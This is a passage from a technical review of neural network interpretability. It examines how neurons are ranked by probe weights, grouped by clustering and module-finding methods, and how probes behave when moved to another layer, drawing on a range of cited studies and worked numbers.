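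prediction error + λ₁ · (sum of |w|) + λ₂ · (sum of w²).

Statisticians call this combination of a sparsity penalty and a ridge penalty the elastic net. The ridge term spreads weight over correlated neurons, so the probe doesn't keep one and drop its near-copies.

For each label, Dalvi and colleagues took the neurons that held a small percentage of the total absolute weight, then raised the percentage in steps, adding the new neurons to the ranking each time. They checked the ranking by retraining and by masking, which keeps the old probe and sets all but the chosen neurons to zero. The results for English parts of speech in a translation model were as follows.

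| Neurons kept | Accuracy of the old probe (masking) | Accuracy of a new probe (retraining) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The gap between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked neurons is 54 points under masking and 8.5 points after retraining. Masking almost guarantees a large gap because the old probe gives the bottom neurons weights close to zero, so it can't use whatever information they contain. Retraining is the fairer test, and it shows that the bottom neurons also carry most of the information.

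A simple baseline that gives every word its most frequent part of speech scores 91.6%, more than the top 10% of neurons do after retraining. Neurons that only identify words could therefore produce these scores without representing grammatical categories. Some individual neurons did look convincing. For one of them, nine of the ten words that produced the strongest responses were months, and the other was "presidential".

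Choosing the strength of the penalties is awkward, because they affect the ranking much more than the accuracy. The probe scored 94.0% without penalties and 93.4% with the ones that Dalvi and colleagues chose by hand. Durrani and colleagues automated the choice with the score

0.5 · (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 · (A_none − A_penalty),

where the first bracket is the masking gap between the top and bottom 20% of neurons, and the second is the accuracy lost to the penalties. This saves work, but it picks the penalties that make the masking test come out well. A large gap in a later masking test is then partly a product of the selection.

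Durrani and colleagues trained one probe on all 13 layers of BERT joined together (9,984 coordinates), so this is not strictly a same-layer experiment. For parts of speech, a probe retrained on the top 400 or so coordinates came within half a point of the full probe's accuracy (95.9% against 96.0%). Labeling each word's syntactic role, a harder task, needed 1,500 coordinates. The ranking also separated useful coordinates from the rest less well on that task. Under masking, BERT's top 20% scored 75.1% and a random 20% scored 71.1%. In ELMo, an older LSTM model, the scores were 68.2% and 41.2%.

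Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Later work changed how researchers test a ranking as well as how they compute one.

### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Retraining measures the ranking and the probe together. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the two by testing every ranking with more than one probe. They tested 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer in multilingual BERT, drawn from nine languages, including Arabic, Finnish and Turkish, 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, number and gender, and three layers. They repeated the work on a similar model, XLM-R.

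They compared three rankings. One sorts the coordinates by absolute probe weight. Another comes from a Gaussian probe, which assumes that activations are normally distributed and adds, at each step, the coordinate that most improves its predictions. The last, which they call Probeless, uses no probe. For an attribute with two values, the score of coordinate j is

|average of hⱼ for one value − average of hⱼ for the other|,

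and for more values it is the sum over all pairs. This is essentially Haufe's activation pattern for a yes-or-no label, so the comparison between Probeless and probe weights also tests the theory. Antverg and Belinkov added a reversed version of each ranking and a random one, and gave all seven to a linear probe and to the Gaussian probe.

In roughly half of the combinations, one probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. Accuracy can therefore be used to compare two rankings only if both are tested with the same probe. With the same probe, top-ranked coordinates generally gave higher accuracy than random ones, and random ones gave higher accuracy than bottom-ranked ones, so all three methods find relevant coordinates.

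With few coordinates, the linear probe was more accurate when they were chosen by the Gaussian ranking than when they were chosen by its own weights. Its own ranking was more accurate only for larger sets. This weakens the case for naming a small group of neurons by its probe weights.

For larger sets of neurons, the choice of ranking makes little difference. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) trained probes to recognise single parts of speech from a few of the 768 coordinates in a BERT layer. Half of the examples were positive, so guessing would score 50%.

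| Coordinates | Chosen at random | Chosen by Probeless | Chosen by ridge weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 81% | 92% | 95% |
| 100 | 92% | 96% | 98% |

An arbitrary set of 100 coordinates reaches 92% accuracy on average, so that accuracy is not good evidence for calling a particular set "the noun group".

### How many neurons one concept needs

Gurnee and colleagues limited the probe to k neurons and varied k. They studied seven Pythia models (open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and more than 100 properties of text, including its language, the part of speech of a word and the occupation of a person it mentions. Trying every set of neurons is only possible for very small k, since a layer of 4,096 neurons contains about 11 billion sets of three. So they first discarded neurons whose average activation differed little between positive and negative examples. For small k, an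 exact algorithm then found the best set among the rest. For larger k, they fitted a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights and refitted, repeating this from 256 neurons down to one.

The first filter removes suppressors, such as the length neuron in the two-neuron toxicity example, because their average activation is the same for both classes. The probe loses some accuracy without them, but the remaining neurons are safer to name.

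How performance changes with k depends on the kind of concept. For broad properties of a passage, such as being in French or in the programming language Go, a single neuron in the middle layers was often enough. In the early layers, many single neurons separated the compound word "social security" almost perfectly from other phrases containing one of the two words, but they also responded to many unrelated phrases in a wider range of text. When Gurnee and colleagues added the activations of three such neurons, the sum was nearly always higher for "social security" than for anything else. Across their 21 compound words, the probe's error fell steadily as k grew, then levelled off. A few neurons per word stood out, but even the fiftieth best was a good predictor on its own.

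The model may have spread one concept over k neurons, but Gurnee and colleagues give two other explanations for such a curve. The model may have separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and so on, in which case a probe for athletes needs all of them although none represents athletes in general. Or the concept may be a combination. For example, a probe for living female footballers might need one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for football. Separate neurons are easy to recognise because only one of them responds to any given athlete, but a combination is harder to tell apart from a single concept spread over several neurons.

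Even a single neuron with a high F1 score can be mislabeled. F1 combines the share of true cases that a neuron detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. One neuron studied by Gurnee and colleagues identified titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of everything that activated it. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to lower the score.

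Probes for programming languages and facts about people needed fewer neurons in larger models, while probes for parts of speech and compound words needed about the same number. Larger models may also split a concept across several neurons. Where a small model has one neuron for text in capitals, a large one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

### Agreement between methods is not truth

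Nobody knows which neurons encode "noun", so a ranking of neurons can't be checked against a correct one. Fan and colleagues used an idea from voting theory and scored each ranking method by how much it agrees with the others. They compared six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R: probe weights with three different penalties, the Gaussian probe, Probeless, and a method that measures how often high activation coincides with the concept. Their basic measure divides the number of neurons that two methods both choose by the number that at least one of them chooses.

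Probeless agreed most with the other ranking methods, with an average agreement of 0.27 for parts of speech in BERT. The elastic net averaged 0.26, the Gaussian probe 0.09 and a random choice 0.02. Fan and colleagues emphasise the pairs that agreed much more, such as Probeless and the elastic net, whose overlap reached 66% in one layer. But even the best method averaged only 0.27, so the labels of individual neurons still depend heavily on the method.

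Agreement also has a serious weakness as a standard because, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, methods that resemble each other can form a "lobby". Three of their six methods are logistic regression with different penalties, and all six use the same labels and activations. If most of the proper nouns in the data begin with a capital letter, all six may give a high rank to a coordinate that detects capitals. A method that disagrees with the others may also be right. The Gaussian probe came last for agreement, but its ranking was the best for small sets in Antverg and Belinkov's accuracy tests. The ridge penalty had the highest accuracy in the table above but a below-average agreement score of 0.18.

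Agreement between rankings from different datasets is better evidence. Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 coordinates for grammatical number in Spanish with those in French. With the Probeless ranking, the two lists shared 70 coordinates, compared with 13 expected by chance. The labels and sentences differ between the two languages, so an accident of one dataset can't easily explain the overlap. Rankings by probe weight overlapped less across languages.

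### Coordinates that the model uses

The top-ranked coordinates may encode tense without being the ones the model relies on to produce the right tense. To test for this, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top coordinates and observed which words the model then predicted. They counted a change as successful if the model predicted the same word in a different form, for example "made" instead of "makes".

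In most cases, setting about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 to zero did not affect the output, and when zeroing did cause errors, they were mostly unrelated to the attribute. Shifting the coordinates towards their average for the attribute's other value worked much better. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless coordinates produced the right word in the wrong form in 37% of predictions, compared with none when the same 50 were set to zero.

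Probeless did better here than its accuracy would suggest. In 19 of 24 comparisons on multilingual BERT, it changed the word's form more often than the ranking by probe weight did. The result for XLM-R was much less clear, with 11 wins for Probeless, 8 for probe weights and 5 ties. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select coordinates that the model uses, although many of them also serve other purposes.

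The comparison is biased towards Probeless, however. The intervention shifts each coordinate in proportion to the difference between its averages, and Probeless ranks coordinates by the same difference. Its top coordinates therefore receive the largest shifts, which are more likely to change the output. A coordinate with equal averages doesn't move, even if the model depends on it. A fairer test would give each ranking the same total change. The experiment shows that the best coordinates for a probe are not necessarily the best ones for changing what the model does, but it is weaker evidence that differences between averages identify the coordinates the model uses.

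### Differences in scale, and what newer studies do

Weights also depend on how much each neuron varies. Sajjad and colleagues note that the variance of neurons differs strikingly between layers, which affects linear probes in particular. The ridge formula of Emneby and colleagues shows how. An example is three uncorrelated neurons that each have a correlation of 0.3 with a concept of variance 1, but have standard deviations of 0.1, 1 and 10.

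| Standard deviation | Weight without a penalty | Weight with λ/n = 1 | Weight with λ/n = 1 after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The three neurons are equally informative. Without a penalty, the one that varies least gets a hundred times the weight of the one that varies most, and with a penalty the middle one ranks first. Standardising, which means subtracting each neuron's average and dividing by its standard deviation before fitting the probe, makes the weights equal. Sajjad and colleagues recommend it for every neuron probe. It matters most when a probe covers several layers, because a difference in scale can move a whole layer up or down the ranking. Probeless has a related fault, because it uses raw differences between averages and so favours neurons that vary a lot.

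Several newer studies avoid the problem by scoring each neuron separately. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025), which looks for neurons that distinguish original from AI-generated prose, ranks 98,304 neurons by Cohen's d and keeps the top 500. Cohen's d is the difference between averages divided by the neuron's standard deviation. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) sorts sentences by a neuron's value before the nonlinearity and measures how consistently the sentences with the concept rank highest. Multiplying all the values by ten doesn't change the order, so scale doesn't affect the score. But a neuron whose value reliably falls when the concept appears gets a low score, although a probe could use it just as well.

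Wilam shows that even standardising involves a choice, because a neuron may vary by different amounts when the model reads "len" on the first line of a program and when it reads "len" twenty lines later. He therefore measures the standard deviation separately for each type of token and each fifth of the prompt, and finds that coarser measures select different neurons. He also generates each set of prompts twice, with different surrounding code, and compares the top 5% of neurons from the two versions. Two random selections would overlap by 0.05, and no other comparison can be expected to exceed the overlap between the two versions. This overlap is a better reference point than agreement between methods because it measures how much of the ranking stays the same when the data changes.

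*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) still ranks neurons by probe weights, alongside Probeless and a ranking by high activation. The move towards scoring neurons one at a time is consistent with the older results but doesn't test them. The evidence that Probeless does better in interventions comes mainly from multilingual BERT and some single-language models of the same generation, and the results for XLM-R supported it only weakly. The problems with scale and with correlated neurons apply to current models too.

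### From neurons that a probe chose to groups it never saw

Every set of neurons in these experiments was selected for its relation to the concept, which gave it an advantage over a clustered group. About 400 coordinates were enough to predict parts of speech in BERT because they came from the top of a ranked list of 9,984. The random sets are a better guide to what to expect from a group that an algorithm formed without labels. An accuracy of 92% at recognising nouns is not unusual for a group of 100 coordinates in a BERT layer.

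The two kinds of group also differ in composition. A probe benefits from neurons that complement each other, such as the three for "social security", which all respond to that phrase but otherwise respond to different things. An algorithm that groups neurons by how similar their activations are would probably separate these three, and the label "social security" would then not fit any of the resulting groups.

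Of the measures above, probe weights transfer worst to groups found without supervision. Each weight depends on all the other neurons the probe could use, and the best weights change once those neurons are gone. This is why the bottom 10% of neurons in the translation model rose from 15.8% to 80.6% when Dalvi and colleagues retrained the probe. A standardised difference between averages involves only one neuron, so it stays the same however an algorithm groups the neurons. This makes it a better starting point for naming a group than the group's share of the weight.

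Clustering doesn't use the labels to choose neurons, so a search for accurate neurons can't have inflated a clustered group's score, as it can a selected group's. This advantage is lost if the researcher then tries hundreds of concepts on the group and reports the one that fits best.

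## Studies that find neuron groups without labels and then name them

An algorithm that groups neurons without concept labels still groups them by some property, such as their weights, their activations or their effects on the output. A name for a group is plausible only if it describes what its members share. "Toxicity" may be a suitable name for neurons grouped by their activations if they all detect toxic inputs. It may also suit neurons grouped by their effects if they all promote toxic output, even if they respond to quite different inputs.

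Most studies that find such groups leave them unnamed or name them without a probe.

### Neurons that are wired together

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, didn't use activations at all. They treated image classifiers as graphs in which the absolute weight between two neurons in adjacent layers is the strength of their connection. An algorithm called spectral clustering then divided each graph into groups with strong connections inside and weak ones outside. They measured the quality of a division by

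n-cut = sum over groups of (strength of connections that leave the group) / (strength of all connections of the group's neurons).

Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group. Filan and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits using dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They pruned nine tenths of the weights and divided the neurons into ten groups. The average share was 67%, and it rose to 74% when they shuffled the weights within each layer. All ten networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their 320 shuffled versions, so the groups aren't an accident, though most of their connection strength still leaves them.

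Filan and colleagues did not name the groups, and concept names would fit them poorly. Connections run only between adjacent layers, so a group usually spans several layers. One group could contain neurons for edges, loops and the digit 8. A probe for loops might identify that group, but "loop" would describe only one stage of its processing.

### Neurons that respond alike or act alike

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared groups based on responses with groups based on effects. They analysed 249 small networks trained on handwritten digits, with 64 neurons per hidden layer, and used four measures of how similar two neurons in a layer are:

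- how strongly their activations vary together over the images
- how far they are sensitive to the same pixels
- how far they affect the same output scores
- how far the effect of one on the network's error depends on the activity of the other

The four measures each have a normalised and an unnormalised version, for eight in total. For each version, an algorithm searched for the grouping with the most similarity inside groups, relative to chance.

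Lange and colleagues expected the eight groupings of the same neurons to be very similar. Groupings based on responses agreed fairly well with one another, as did groupings based on effects, but the two kinds agreed little with each other. Much of the agreement among the effect-based groupings was already present in untrained networks, so it is poor evidence that training organised the neurons by function.

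Lange and colleagues didn't name their groups either, but their result matters for naming groups with a probe. Retraining and correlation use only the neurons' responses. If one neuron responds to a horizontal bar, another responds to a slanted stroke, and both raise the score for the digit 7, an effect-based method groups them together, but a probe for horizontal bars describes only half of the group. The cosine method suits effect-based groups better, although it covers only what neurons write directly.

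All eight measures also ignore sign, so a group can mix neurons with opposite responses, which the correlation route would average away.

### Splitting a layer into experts

Some language models divide their MLP layers into blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. MoEfication finds blocks like these in an ordinary model by sorting neurons with similar reading weights into groups of equal size. Neurons in the same group tend to activate on the same inputs, but the technique doesn't use their value vectors, so one expert may write many different things.

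Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, split each MLP layer of an image model into 96 experts and each MLP layer of the language model Mistral 7B into 128. They used labelled data to select neurons for each topic, for example by comparing a neuron's average absolute activation on biology texts with its average on general text, and then measured how unevenly each topic's neurons were spread over the experts. The spread was more uneven in the trained models than in untrained copies, and in Mistral the difference was clearer in the early and late layers than in the middle. They didn't name the experts, but topic names would presumably be least reliable in the middle layers.

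The untrained models also had some structure in the neurons selected for topics, but not in the experts. Even in networks with random weights, some image classes and text sources shared many of their neurons, and the pattern of overlaps resembled the one in the trained models. This is probably because similar inputs produce similar activations in almost any network. A group that responds to both physics and chemistry texts may therefore exist because the texts are similar, not because the model learned a "science" group. Pochinkov and colleagues tested only one untrained copy of each model.

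Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) come closest to naming such groups with a probe, in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*. They split layers of T5, an older Google language model, into 16 groups of neurons each, called experts. They then measured how well single neurons predict 576 labelled distinctions, of which 529 concern two senses of a word, 39 concern true and false facts, and 8 concern tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They trained no probe and instead used a neuron's highest activation in a text as its prediction. For each distinction, they selected the 1% of neurons in the layer that predicted it best. An expert counts as "semantic", "knowledge" or "task" if it contains significantly more of the selected neurons than expected by chance (p < 0.001).

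| Groups in T5 | Semantic | Knowledge | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Random groups of the same size | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Random groups in an untrained T5 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A quarter of the random groups in the trained model qualified as "semantic". The significance test assumes that the neurons selected for one pair of word senses are independent of those selected for another, but the same neurons are often selected for many pairs, so a random group that happens to include a few of them gets a high total. The comparison with random groups gives good evidence for the name "task" but weak evidence for "semantic", although both names passed the significance test.

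Zhang and colleagues also added noise to the experts that best predicted four of the tasks. Disturbing a tenth of the experts in the last four layers reduced average accuracy roughly to the level of guessing. But accuracy also fell on five datasets that weren't used to choose the experts, and the study compared these experts with individual neurons, not with other experts. The experts affect the model's accuracy, but the experiment doesn't link any of them to a particular task.

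*NEAT* (2025) scores neurons using vectors for a chosen concept, clusters them by their scores, and then switches off the cluster with the highest average effect. Because the concept shapes the clusters, they can't be used to test whether a probe would correctly name a group found without labels.

### One partition for the whole model

ULCMOD, a method from Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, sorts the neurons of all layers at once. It also sorts the prompts, and it pairs each set of neurons with a set of prompts to form a module. The input is a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each prompt. Each entry is the neuron's average absolute activation over the prompt's tokens, standardised so that neurons with different scales are comparable. For K modules with neuron sets U₁ to U_K and prompt sets S₁ to S_K, the method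 maximises

L = ξ · B.

Here ξ is the average entry over all pairs of a neuron and a prompt that belong to the same module. It is high if neurons are unusually active on the prompts of their own module. The second factor,

B = K / (1/(|U₁||S₁|) + … + 1/(|U_K||S_K|)),

is the harmonic mean of the module sizes. It drops sharply if even one module is tiny, which rules out solutions with one giant module and a few scraps.

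The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest L, then does the same for each prompt, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

Yu and colleagues applied the method to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used 8,400 prompts from seven categories (coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing), leaving out any prompt that fitted more than one category. To name a module, they gave a language model the prompts on which the module's neurons had the highest average activation and asked what these prompts had in common. One answer named five modules, and the names included "Creative Writing & Narrative Generation", "Algorithmic & Competitive Programming Problems" and "Short, Direct Queries".

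These names describe sets of prompts and are then applied to the neurons. Taking absolute values means a neuron counts as active on a prompt even if its activation there is strongly negative. Since the prompts came in seven distinct categories, names such as "programming" and "writing" were likely from the start.

Yu and colleagues used a linear probe to predict each prompt's category, not to name the modules. They calculated the average activation of each module on each prompt and trained a linear classifier on these K numbers. The results below are for the largest model, on 1,400 prompts that they had not used to find the modules.

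| Number of modules | L, ULCMOD (millions) | L, best other method (millions) | Accuracy, ULCMOD | Accuracy, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.6 | 43.9 | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 16.9 | 75.4% | 73.4% |
| 15 | 13.8 | 7.7 | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| 20 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 81.8% | 79.9% |

### Why a high score doesn't validate the names

ULCMOD's lead on L is expected because it is the only one of these methods that maximises L. If the table contained only independent noise, sorting the neurons into ten modules would give a ξ of about 0.06. The largest Qwen model reached 0.70, so some neurons and prompts clearly belong together. But L doesn't take concepts into account, so it can't distinguish a module for programming from one for long prompts with many brackets. Either would score well if its neurons were unusually active on the same prompts.

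L is also a poor guide to how much information the modules carry about the categories. With 20 modules, ULCMOD's L was more than twice that of the best other method, but its accuracy was only two points higher. Among the other methods, with ten modules, spectral co-clustering had a higher L than agglomerative clustering (16.9 versus 9.8) but a lower accuracy (64.9% versus 73.0%).

The 82% accuracy is better evidence than L, but the classifier uses all the modules at once, so its accuracy doesn't show that the "programming" module is about programming. Yu and colleagues also didn't test a random partition, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy depends on how they grouped the neurons.

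Each neuron must belong to exactly one module, which Yu and colleagues describe as a simplification that captures a neuron's main function. They suggest looking for additional functions afterwards. But a neuron that responds to both snow and dogs, like the one Oikarinen and Weng found, gets only one of the two names, and a neuron unrelated to any module still gets a name. The largest model has ten modules of roughly 50,000 neurons each, and a single name can hardly be true of every neuron in a module. The names also depend on K. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a module called "Algorithmic Programming" at K = 10 splits at K = 20 into more specialised modules, including one for debugging and one for system programming. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence of a hierarchy in the model, but most clustering methods would split a large group if they had to produce more groups.

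Yu and colleagues draw conclusions from the names. The neurons of the "Information Retrieval" module are mostly in the lowest layers, so they infer that retrieving information requires only low-layer processing. They didn't ablate any module, so their claim about how the model uses these neurons rests on a summary of prompts.

A name is also of little use if the group doesn't recur in new data. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, tested whether groups found with independent component analysis recur. This technique, borrowed from brain imaging, separates mixed signals. The groups consist of coordinates of the MLP layers' output vectors, which are not neurons in the strict sense. The researchers extracted ten numbered template groups from 100 texts of each of four kinds, then searched for similar groups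 in single new texts. They counted two groups as a match if the groups shared more than a fifth of their combined members. The matches total 2,716 in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B, so names for the ChatGLM3-6B templates would rarely apply to a new text. Liu and colleagues suspect that ten groups are too few for larger models.

### Neurons that influence the same predictions

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, group neurons by their influence on what the model predicts next. They searched Meta's Llama-3.1-8B for groups ("communities") using 10 million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, plus about half a million from more specialised sources. For each prompt x, they took the model's most probable next token ŷ and scored neuron j in layer ℓ by

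a = |h · ∂ log p(ŷ | x) / ∂h|,

where h is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt. The derivative measures how sensitive the prediction is to the neuron. Multiplied by h, it gives a linear estimate of how much log p would change if one set the neuron to zero. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a derivative of −0.3 gets a score of 0.6. The absolute value means that neurons that oppose a prediction count as much as neurons that support it.

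For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. They then built a graph that connected two neurons if they were selected together at least five times and at least eight standard deviations more often than their individual frequencies would predict. The Leiden algorithm divided this graph into densely connected groups. The researchers ran it at six levels of detail and pooled the results, keeping groups of up to 128 neurons. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were selected on more than a fifth of all prompts.

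They tested the groups on another 10 million prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far an ablation changes the model's probabilities for the next token. It is zero if nothing changes. If the model was certain of a token and the ablation reduces its probability to p, the divergence is −ln p, so a value of 0.7 means a fall to about 50% and a value of 0.2 a fall to about 82%. A group explains a prompt if it passes three tests in the same set of layers:

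- **Necessity:** setting the group's neurons to zero gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** setting all the other MLP neurons in these layers to zero, except the always-on ones, gives a divergence of at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity:** setting all the MLP neurons in these layers to zero, except the always-on ones, gives a divergence of at least 0.7.

Layer necessity rules out a trivial way to pass the sufficiency test. If a layer's MLP neurons don't affect a prediction, one could keep any few of them, or none, and the prediction would stay the same.

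One of the groups contains six neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. It helps the model follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 prompts that ended in "an". They chose these prompts without regard to whether the group had passed the tests on them.

| Ablation in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the probability of the original top token |
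|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove all MLP neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four always-on ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

These layers have 86,016 neurons, and the model still works on these prompts with nearly all of them removed. Attention and the other layers still work normally, so the six neurons are sufficient only within their own layers. Removing just the six does more damage than removing nearly all the others, perhaps because some of the remaining neurons raise the probability of words that don't fit.

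The group's name doesn't apply equally to all its members. The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect when it is the only one left, but the others can replace it, and removing any single neuron barely changes the prediction. Removing neurons one at a time would therefore miss the group's function. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raises the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

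The communities explain 10.3% of the test prompts in at least one layer, 8.7% in at least four layers and 3.3% in at least twelve. Some successes will happen by chance because there are thousands of groups and many sets of layers to try. When Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, the shuffled groups still explained about 3%. This is a strict comparison because the shuffled groups contain the same influential neurons.

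A smaller run with a million prompts is more directly relevant to probes, which also use activations. Selecting neurons by activation strength, without the derivative, produced groups that explained at most 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups. Groups selected with the full score explained 9.9%. The run didn't include methods such as ULCMOD, but it suggests that neurons with high activations on the same prompts often don't determine the model's predictions together.

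### How the communities got their names

Shilov and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, classify 5,281 communities. For each community, they gave it up to 100 prompts on which the community had passed the tests, along with the actual next token and the studied model's predictions before and after the community was removed. They told it to judge by the change in the predictions, not by the topic of the text. The names therefore describe a community's effects rather than its inputs, which Yu and colleagues' names describe.

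These names are still hypotheses. The language model received only prompts on which a community had passed the tests, so a name may be too broad or too narrow for other text, and Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate. The name of the "an" group is better supported, because 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the group passed end in "an", and the results on the 8,000 independently chosen prompts show that the group matters for most uses of the article.

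The largest class, 42.3% of the communities, completes common phrases such as "each other". Another 19.5% suppress particular tokens. Grammar accounts for 2.9% and topics for 9.0%, so only about one community in eight has a function that researchers usually train probes for. If a researcher chose names from a list of topics and parts of speech, the other communities would also get a best match, but it would usually be wrong.

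Labeling by correlation can also get the effect of suppressing communities backwards. Two neurons in layer 29 lower the probability of words like "fraction", and removing them raises the probability of "fractions" from 0.21 to 0.74 on one prompt. These neurons may well be most active where "fraction" is a plausible next word, so correlation could suggest that they promote it.

### What a part-of-speech probe would call the "an" group

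This example is hypothetical, because nobody seems to have run a part-of-speech probe on the six neurons. It assumes that they are active on "an" and on no other token, which the ablations suggest but don't prove. It also assumes that 10% of tokens are determiners (words such as "the", "a", "an" and "this") and that 0.4% are "an".

The group's activity then has a correlation of 0.19 with the label "determiner" and slightly negative correlations with "noun", "verb" and every other part of speech, so a researcher who picks the best match would call it the determiner group. But a new probe trained on the six neurons could recognise "an" and would miss the other 96% of determiners. On a test set in which half of the tokens are determiners, it would be right only 52% of the time.

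The label "determiner" is true of the token that activates the group, but it doesn't describe what the group does. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model predicts "essential", while the model without the group predicts "crucial". The first sound of the predicted word changes from a vowel to a consonant. A probe for the predicted word's part of speech wouldn't detect this change either, because both words are adjectives.

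A probe for whether the next word starts with a vowel would match the group better. But the group doesn't activate before "apple" in "the apple", so even this probe would match it only occasionally. A probe for the token "an" itself would match best, though its label would still leave out the group's effect on the next word.

That name would also fit a neuron with a different function. The LessWrong post *We found an neuron in GPT-2* describes a single MLP neuron in GPT-2 Large that is crucial for predicting "an". This neuron has to act on the token before "an", so a part-of-speech probe applied there would label it with whatever part of speech usually precedes "an", perhaps verb or preposition.

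The six Llama neurons are all in different layers, so a probe trained on the MLP activations of one layer takes at most one of them as input. A researcher who used that probe to name the whole group would have to assume that its label also holds in at least five layers the probe wasn't trained on.

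## Measurements of probes moved from one layer to another

A researcher who uses a probe from layer 20 to name neurons in layer 5 has to assume that the probe direction represents the same concept in both layers. This is easy to test by applying the probe, unchanged, to the residual stream at layer 5 and checking whether it still predicts the labels. Few studies have done this for many pairs of layers. Much of the evidence comes instead from moving a probe to another context, to a retrained version of the same model or to a different model, which raises most of the same problems.

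### Why a probe can work in another layer

A probe on the activations of one MLP layer can't be moved to another MLP layer, because its weights are tied to specific neurons. Its weight for neuron 17 doesn't apply to neuron 17 of the next layer, which has different reading weights and a different value vector. The numbering is arbitrary, since shuffling the neurons within a layer along with their weights wouldn't change the model's behavior.

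The residual stream is different because every layer adds its output to the same vector. If a researcher takes a probe from layer s and applies it to a later layer t, then

w · h_t + b = (w · h_s + b) + w · (everything written between s and t).

The old logit is still part of the sum, so the probe keeps working if the later writes add little along w or strengthen the concept along it. By the same equation, the stream at a layer before s lacks the writes between the two layers, which may be the ones that add the concept.

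### What a change in direction costs

Suppose that the average activations of toxic and harmless comments lie 4 standard deviations apart, with equal noise in all directions. If a probe's direction has a cosine of c with the line between the averages, the averages lie only 4c standard deviations apart along the probe's direction. With the threshold halfway between the classes, the probe's accuracy is Φ(2c), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Its AUROC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, is Φ(4c/√2).

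| Cosine with the concept's direction in the new layer | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.1 | 57.9% | 61.1% |

A probe still performs surprisingly well at a cosine of 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees). At a cosine of 0.1 it is almost useless, even though that is more than six times the typical cosine between random directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. An alignment far stronger than chance can therefore still be too weak to justify a label.

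Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive a more general version. They take the direction that separates red squares from red circles and use it to separate blue squares from blue circles. The share of errors is approximately

Φ(−(d / 2σ) · cos θ),

where d is the distance between the averages for blue squares and blue circles, σ is the noise along the probe, and θ is the angle between the direction for red shapes and the direction for blue ones. The formula closely matched the errors of a network they trained on synthetic data. It concerns transfer between contexts, not layers, but the geometry is the same if one replaces "red" and "blue" with two layers of the same residual stream.

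Yang and colleagues also prove, for two common nonlinear functions, that a concept's directions in different contexts are less aligned after the nonlinearity than before it. They find signs of this in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. This is a problem for probes on MLP neurons, because those neurons' activations come after the nonlinearity.

### Shifted averages, scale and later writes

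Yang and colleagues' formula assumes that the researcher first centres the new activations, so that the threshold lies halfway between the classes. Without this step, a probe with a perfect direction can still fail. Suppose all activations move by 4 standard deviations along the probe direction between two layers. Nearly all harmless comments now lie above the old threshold, and accuracy falls from 97.7% to 51.1%. AUROC stays at 99.8% because the order of the comments hasn't changed.

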